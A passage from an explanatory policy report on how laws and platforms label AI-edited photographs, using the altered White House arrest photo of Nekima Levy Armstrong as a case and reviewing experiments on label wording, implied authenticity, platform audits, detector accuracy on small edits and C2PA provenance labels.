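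Fair-trial rules came closer to covering the post. The prosecution may not make public statements, including social media posts, that could influence potential jurors' feelings about a case, according to Hola America News. This restriction depends on the effect on jurors, not the editing method, so a genuine photograph with a prejudicial caption could also break it. The White House is not the prosecution, but Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer with no reported role in the case, told The Intercept that it controls the attorney general, and that he would try to use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, expected neither a dismissal nor any meaningful penalty.

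Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, soon tried something similar. He asked the court to change the conditions of her release and cited the picture as a sign of "nakedly obvious bad faith", according to The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*. He also called the picture defamation, which would be an ordinary civil claim. The criminal case continues, and the Department of Justice's *UNITED STATES vs. Levy-Armstrong et al* lists charges of conspiracy against religious freedom and interference with worship. In *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*, Burris reported on 10 November that the defence was disputing how the indictment quotes Levy Armstrong.

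If the White House posted the picture today, it would probably have to label it for viewers in the EU, assuming AI made the tears. It might invoke the exception for prosecuting crime, but that exception requires a law authorising the use, and publicising an arrest with a false expression is hard to describe as part of a prosecution. In the United States, a California toolmaker would have to add a hidden mark, but no state law in the table would clearly require the White House to label the post.

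The toolmaker's mark would help only if checks on it gave consistent answers. The EU requires marking systems to be reliable, meaning accurate under normal conditions, and robust, meaning accurate after someone has altered the file. The Intercept does not report whether the two SynthID checks used the same file, which would make the problem one of reliability, or whether the second used a compressed copy, which would make it one of robustness.

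### The same tears painted by hand

Suppose that a White House editor had painted the tears with a digital brush and that the result looked exactly the same.

| Rule | Tears made with generative AI | Tears painted by hand |
|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | Mark | None |
| EU labelling duty for deep fakes | Label | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms may add a prominent marking | The same |
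| China's deep synthesis rules | Mark and visible label | None |
| India's 2026 rules | Covered if people would take the picture for real | The same |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Hidden mark | None |
| State election laws | Depends on timing and purpose | The same |
| C2PA record | "Edited", with the AI composite code | "Drawing", with the code for human edits |
| YouTube | Disclosure | None since May 2026 |
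| TikTok | Label, and possibly a ban | The same |
| X | Ban if the picture risks serious harm or confusion | The same |

Each rule's official text shows whether the rule depends on AI, but judging whether the tears meet its other conditions requires interpretation, as in the larger table.

Five of the eleven rules no longer require anything when the editor uses a brush, although the viewer's mistaken belief about Levy Armstrong is the same in both versions. Only the C2PA record applies to both versions and also distinguishes them, and it does so only if the editor's software writes such records.

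Many real edits fall between the two columns. Painting with an ordinary brush in a program such as Photoshop does not produce AI output, even though the program has AI functions. The Commission excludes content that results from simple data processing, and gives a rendered frame as its example. If an editor generates a wet cheek with AI, pastes it onto the photograph and blends the edges by hand, the picture still counts as synthetic and the duties still apply.

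For the actual arrest photograph, an EU authority would have had to decide which column applied using two contradictory SynthID results and an admission of alteration that, as reported, did not name the software. X's moderators could have skipped that question because their rule depends on what the alteration conveys.

The strongest reason for limiting the marking duty to AI is that a generative tool can mark every output automatically, whereas the maker of a digital brush has no simple way to tell a false tear from a corrected highlight. This argument is much weaker for the visible label, because the publisher knows that the woman did not cry and could tell viewers so whichever tool made the tears.

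## What labelling too much and too little costs

Researchers have measured some of the harms of rules that label too much or too little, mostly by showing people mock social media posts online. Very few of these studies used lightly retouched photographs, so most of the results apply to partial edits only by analogy.

The results also bear on different kinds of definition:

- Tool-based definitions depend on whether AI did the editing, as China's file mark does.
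- Threshold-based definitions depend on how much changed, and use words such as "substantially" or "significantly".
- Effect-based definitions depend on whether the result gives people a false belief, as X's policy does.
- Record-based definitions depend on what a file's metadata contains, as many automatic platform labels do.

### True posts that carry an AI label

For *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 mock posts to each of 1,354 people in the US and the EU in April 2025. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had ordinary photographs, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. The last group saw the same label, but one in three pictures was labelled wrongly.

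The labels helped people reject false claims with AI pictures. Participants judged these claims correctly 84.9% of the time when the picture was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But the labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI pictures. Going by the coefficients of the statistical model, labelling raised the odds of a correct answer by a little over a fifth for false claims and lowered them by about a fifth for true ones. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

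*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two larger experiments in which 11,044 people rated political news posts. Labels again lowered people's belief in the posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

These results count most directly against tool-based definitions, which attach the same label to true and false posts. They probably don't apply fully to retouched photographs. It is fairly sensible to doubt a claim because its picture is synthetic, since that picture is no evidence that anything happened. Doubting a claim because its photograph had one lamp post removed would be more of a mistake, since the photograph is still good evidence of everything else in it. The closest test is the group that saw wrong labels on some genuine photographs. The group was not significantly worse at judging true claims with genuine photographs,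 but only two of the six such posts it saw were wrongly labelled.

Some experiments found that labels had little or no effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Nearly all of those given a label saying who wrote the text believed the label, but it changed neither their views nor their judgement of the text's accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a representative sample of UK adults rated a news article as less accurate when it was labelled, but it found few wider effects. Both studies used text, and people may react differently to pictures.

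The Dais tested labels on a mock Facebook feed in Canada and found that small ones had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, while full-screen ones worked best. A rule that labels too many pictures may therefore do little harm if the labels are easy to miss, but such labels would also do little to counter misleading pictures.

### Costs to the people who label their work

A label can also damage the reputation of whoever made the picture. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person disclosing it, even among people who had already suspected it. In another study it cites, 565 people rated identical paintings lower on beauty and meaning when told AI had made them.

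This penalty may depend on context. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an older experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Social media feeds now contain both kinds of writing.

*Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026), an experiment with 1,171 people, found that AI-generated news images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, regardless of how the organisation disclosed them. Participants reacted better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. If a newspaper uses AI to blur a witness's face, a label reading only "AI" doesn't tell readers that the purpose was to protect the witness.

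One creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), who produced a finance magazine on Instagram, had used generative fill to fit pictures to the layout without disclosing it. The creator considered the edits minor and worried that viewers would take the whole post for AI work and scroll past. Another interviewee described a backlash against an artist who had used AI only to calibrate the colours of an animation. Photographers complained similarly about Meta's first label, "Made with AI".

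LeeYouk also asked 15 creators to document the AI edits in three posts. The median creator spent about 17 minutes in the app, pauses included. Seven found the work time-consuming, and eight said detailed disclosure could discourage them from using AI in future, but eleven thought the effort added credibility. The system required much more than any current law does, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to the burden of ticking a box.

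Creators also have to contest mistaken labels, as the Beijing user Tang did in court after a platform hid a short post. Evidence of the burden on small businesses is weaker. It consists mainly of warnings from trade bodies such as EuroCommerce, which have an interest in lighter rules, and these warnings do not measure how many hours or sales a small shop would lose.

### How viewers read "AI-generated", "edited" and "manipulated"

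Much of the harm to true posts seems to come from viewers' assumptions about what the label means. In a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi, cited by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, readers found accurate news headlines less credible when labelled "AI-generated", partly because they assumed that AI had done all the work. Viewers who make the same assumption about pictures will mistake a retouched portrait with that label for an invented one.

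Other wording also causes problems. In a 2023 study by Epstein and colleagues, summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people correctly took "AI generated" to describe how content was made, but they thought "manipulated" content was intentionally misleading. The label "manipulated" would therefore be worse for a photographer who removed a dust speck, even though it is literally true.

The most detailed comparison dates from late 2023, when fewer people were familiar with generative AI. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one post with a misleading AI picture. They measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and 0.2 SD is usually considered small.

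| Label | Drop in belief in the claim | What the label told viewers |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated", first experiment | 0.14 SD | AI generated the media |
| "Manipulated", first experiment | 0.27 SD | Someone altered, manipulated or fabricated the media |
| "False", first experiment | 0.23 SD | Independent fact-checkers had reviewed the media |
| "AI-generated", second experiment, average effect | 0.18 SD | AI generated the image |
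| "Altered", second experiment, average effect | 0.12 SD | Someone edited or digitally altered the image |

The label "altered" lowered belief in the claim a little less than "AI-generated" did, but it lowered the credibility of the picture itself by about the same amount (0.24 SD against 0.23). The milder label may therefore do little to protect people who retouch photographs. Viewers also said "AI-generated" helped them more to understand how the picture was made. Since every picture in the experiments was fake, the results don't show how much trust a genuine photograph would lose if it were labelled "altered".

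### Trust in pictures without a label

Incomplete labelling can make people trust whatever has no label. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each saw twelve posts, six with genuine news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label. Participants then rated how likely it was that each pictured event had really happened.

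The "AI-generated" label reduced the perceived authenticity of labelled pictures by 0.27 SD. Seeing labels on some pictures raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled ones by 0.057 SD, about a fifth as much, but this effect applies to many more pictures. Once a feed contains more than about five unlabelled pictures for each labelled one, the total gain in perceived authenticity is larger than the total loss.

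Some of that gain is desirable because it went to genuine photographs, which gained 0.024 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlabelled AI pictures gained 0.011, which was not statistically significant. The study was too small to show whether the two gains differ. If genuine photographs gain most of the trust, incomplete labelling is less harmful than it first appears.

More worryingly, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when some posts had AI labels, participants became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and their odds of a correct answer fell by roughly a seventh. This matters for every definition based on the tool used. If viewers learn that misleading pictures carry AI labels, they may be less suspicious of an old photograph with a false caption or of tears painted with a digital brush. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media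 Online* also found that labelling only some content made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

Platforms may not be able to solve this by explaining that a missing label proves nothing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that in older experiments with fact-checking labels, unlabelled headlines still gained credibility after researchers had explained the policy. Altay and Gilardi, however, found no such effect for AI labels on headlines.

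### How often platforms label AI content

How much this matters depends on how many AI pictures go unlabelled. The news site Indicator tested this by posting 516 AI-made items on five platforms in autumn 2025, and repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 pictures and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In 2025, the research group AI Forensics instead looked at what users found in search results. Rijsbosch and colleagues used both methods in 2026.

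| Audit | Material | Share with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, 2025 | AI pictures and videos in top search results | About half on TikTok, 23% on Instagram |
| Indicator, autumn 2025 | AI items it uploaded itself | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | AI items it uploaded itself | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about half on YouTube, a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Their own uploads with standard provenance signals | 61% |
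| Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026 | Deepfakes on topics such as elections and public safety | 33%, counting only labels the platform applied |

Some samples were tiny. AI Forensics based its Instagram figure on 13 posts, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found 43 deepfakes, 14 of which had a platform's label. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, though, so many people saw the unlabelled material.

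Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share in Indicator's second test than in its first. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms now apply more of the labels themselves, whereas earlier audits found mostly labels that creators had added.

These results matter for record-based definitions because automatic labels depend heavily on metadata. Whether Indicator's uploads got a label depended on the tool that made them, the device and the platform. IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, but that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise some Meta AI pictures that Instagram recognised. The uploads were AI-generated, so the audits provide little evidence of how platforms label a real photograph with one altered face.

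### Detectors and small edits

When a file has no metadata, a platform can use software that looks for traces of AI in the picture itself. Pandolfini and colleagues trained three such detectors only on real and wholly generated pictures, then tested them on about 337,000 pictures with AI-filled regions and 30,600 real ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives an edited picture a higher score than a real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

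When the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, all three detectors performed close to chance. They did much better when it covered more than 20%, but the best one matched its performance on wholly generated pictures only when the edit covered about 65%. That detector scored 0.88 to 0.90 on edits by four older tools but only 0.41 to 0.45 on edits by Adobe's Firefly and the Flux models. Much of that gap could be due to size, because the older tools' edits covered 56% of the picture on average and the Firefly and Flux edits only 5.5%.

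LeeYouk's test of a different detector supports the same conclusion. The detector caught 73% of wholly generated pictures but only 35% of partly edited ones, and it wrongly flagged 3% of the real pictures in the first set and 6% in the second.

Newer training methods may close some of this gap. In *Stay-Positive* (2025), one detector scored 6 out of 100 on the pictures with the smallest repainted areas, where guessing would have scored about 5, and 98 on those with the largest. After the researchers modified it to ignore features typical of real photographs, it scored 97 even on the pictures with the smallest areas. But they tested only pictures edited with Stable Diffusion, and they labelled even the smallest-area group 50%. Test collections often use large edits. One set in *DailyBench* (2026) repaints a rectangle covering 30% of each picture, far more than a removed passer-by or a false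 tear usually takes up.

A platform that relied on such detectors would in effect apply a size threshold that appears in none of the laws. It would label a replaced sky more reliably than a changed facial expression, regardless of the legal definition.

### A worked example with 1,000 photographs

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the detector's two rates, which come from LeeYouk's test of partial edits. Suppose users upload 1,000 photographs, of which 300 have harmless AI edits, 20 have misleading AI edits, and 680 are unedited.

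A broad, tool-based definition covers every AI edit. A narrow, effect-based one covers only misleading edits, so somebody has to judge whether each picture misleads. For example, a good judge might label 70% of the misleading edits and 5% of the harmless ones, while a poor judge might label 40% and 20%.

| Definition and how it is applied | Harmless edits labelled | Misleading edits labelled | Unedited photographs labelled | Share of labelled items that mislead | Misleading items that escape |
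|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, applied perfectly | 300 | 20 | 0 | 6.3% | 0 |
| Broad, but 5 of the 20 misleading edits were painted by hand | 300 | 15 | 0 | 4.8% | 5 |
| Broad, applied by a detector | 105 | 7 | 41 | 4.6% | 13 |
| Narrow, good judge | 15 | 14 | 0 | 48.3% | 6 |
| Narrow, poor judge | 60 | 8 | 0 | 11.8% | 12 |

For the good judge, 14 of the 29 labelled items are misleading. Under the broad definition, even perfect enforcement puts labels on fifteen harmless edits for every misleading one, so a viewer who treated the label as a warning would nearly always be wrong.

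The narrow definition lets more misleading photographs through. Moving from the good judge to the perfectly applied broad rule would catch six more of them and label 285 more harmless photographs, or about 48 for each additional catch. The broad rule is therefore better only if missing one misleading photograph does more harm than about 48 unnecessary labels. That could easily be true shortly before an election, but it seems unlikely for holiday pictures. The broad rule looks much better if it requires only an invisible mark.

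The narrow rule is worth its effort only if the judge labels misleading edits at a higher rate than harmless ones. If both rates were 40%, the share of labelled items that mislead would be 6.3%, the same as under the broad rule, and twelve misleading photographs would go unlabelled. The example also assumes that people who make misleading edits don't try to avoid a label. If they strip the metadata and everyone else leaves it in, a broad record-based rule would label 300 harmless photographs and none of the misleading ones.

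### Graded labels

A graded label uses different wording for different amounts of AI involvement, so it fits definitions based on thresholds. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". Milder wording can therefore reduce the loss of credibility when AI use is light, at least for messages of the kind tested.

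This remedy has the same drawback for partial edits as Meta's less visible notice for edited content. The altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest would probably count as "AI-assisted" and get one of the gentler labels.

*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) compared three levels of label detail on AI-generated images with 105 participants. More detail made the label seem more transparent but did not change how much people engaged with the posts.

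### Labels that say what was changed

LeeYouk's system comes closest to directly testing this remedy on partial edits. Creators could name the editing technique, explain its purpose and mark the altered region, and viewers could open that information. Fourteen of the 15 viewers said it helped them decide how much to trust an image. One viewer had not known that AI could alter details in real photographs.

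Knowing more did not restore trust, however. On a five-point scale, viewers rated the credibility of an example made without AI at 4.27 on average, a partly AI-made one at 2.33 and a wholly generated one at 1.53. The partly AI-made picture scored much closer to the generated one than to the one made without AI, though the pictures also differed in subject. One viewer trusted a post less because an edit to a picture of graves seemed unnecessary, which is a reasonable use of the information.

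The creators' descriptions were also unreliable. All 15 received the same account of how a photograph of a gravesite had been enhanced, yet between them they chose seven different techniques to describe it, and two chose audio clean-up for a still picture. Seven marked no altered region. This is a problem for any rule that relies on people's declarations. Software that records the edit automatically, as a C2PA record can, would avoid many of these mistakes, though LeeYouk did not test that.

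The study had only 15 people in each group and used only pictures about a war, so it can show that the idea is workable but not how large its effect would be. LeeYouk also cites earlier work in which detailed disclosures in news stories made readers check sources more often but trust the outlet less, although they had said they wanted the detail.

### Labels and rules based on misleading effect

In experiments with thousands of participants, researchers have tested labels warning that content may be misleading. In Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, a label that combined "misleading" with "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, more than any other label they tested. Labels that mentioned only AI had almost no effect on people's stated willingness to share a post, while the other labels in the first experiment reduced it.

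Pawelczyk and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference between the labels "Misleading" and "AI-generated", which lowered perceived authenticity by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations respectively. But their "Misleading" label also had small print identifying the media as AI-generated, so the two labels overlapped.

These experiments tested the wording, not the rule behind it. Fact-checkers had already established which pictures were fake, so nobody had to decide whether an unfamiliar edit was misleading. That decision is the hard part of an effect-based definition, as the coders' disagreements over the European Commission's guidelines and the uncertainty in *Kohls v. Bonta* suggest. An experiment would supply the missing rates for the worked example if it gave moderators a mix of harmless and misleading partial edits and compared their decisions under tool-based and effect-based instructions.

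### Labels for genuine pictures

The remaining remedy is to label media that has a reliable record instead of media that is suspect. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway news previews with or without a label based on a C2PA record. The label made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an older experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, in which adding "Verified" labels to some headlines removed the unearned trust in unlabelled ones.

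Like C2PA records in general, such labels would do little for photographers whose older cameras cannot sign files. They could also lend credibility to an edited picture if viewers see that it has a valid record but don't open the record, which might accurately disclose a change to someone's expression. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Feng and colleagues in which participants confused the credibility of provenance indicators with that of the media itself.
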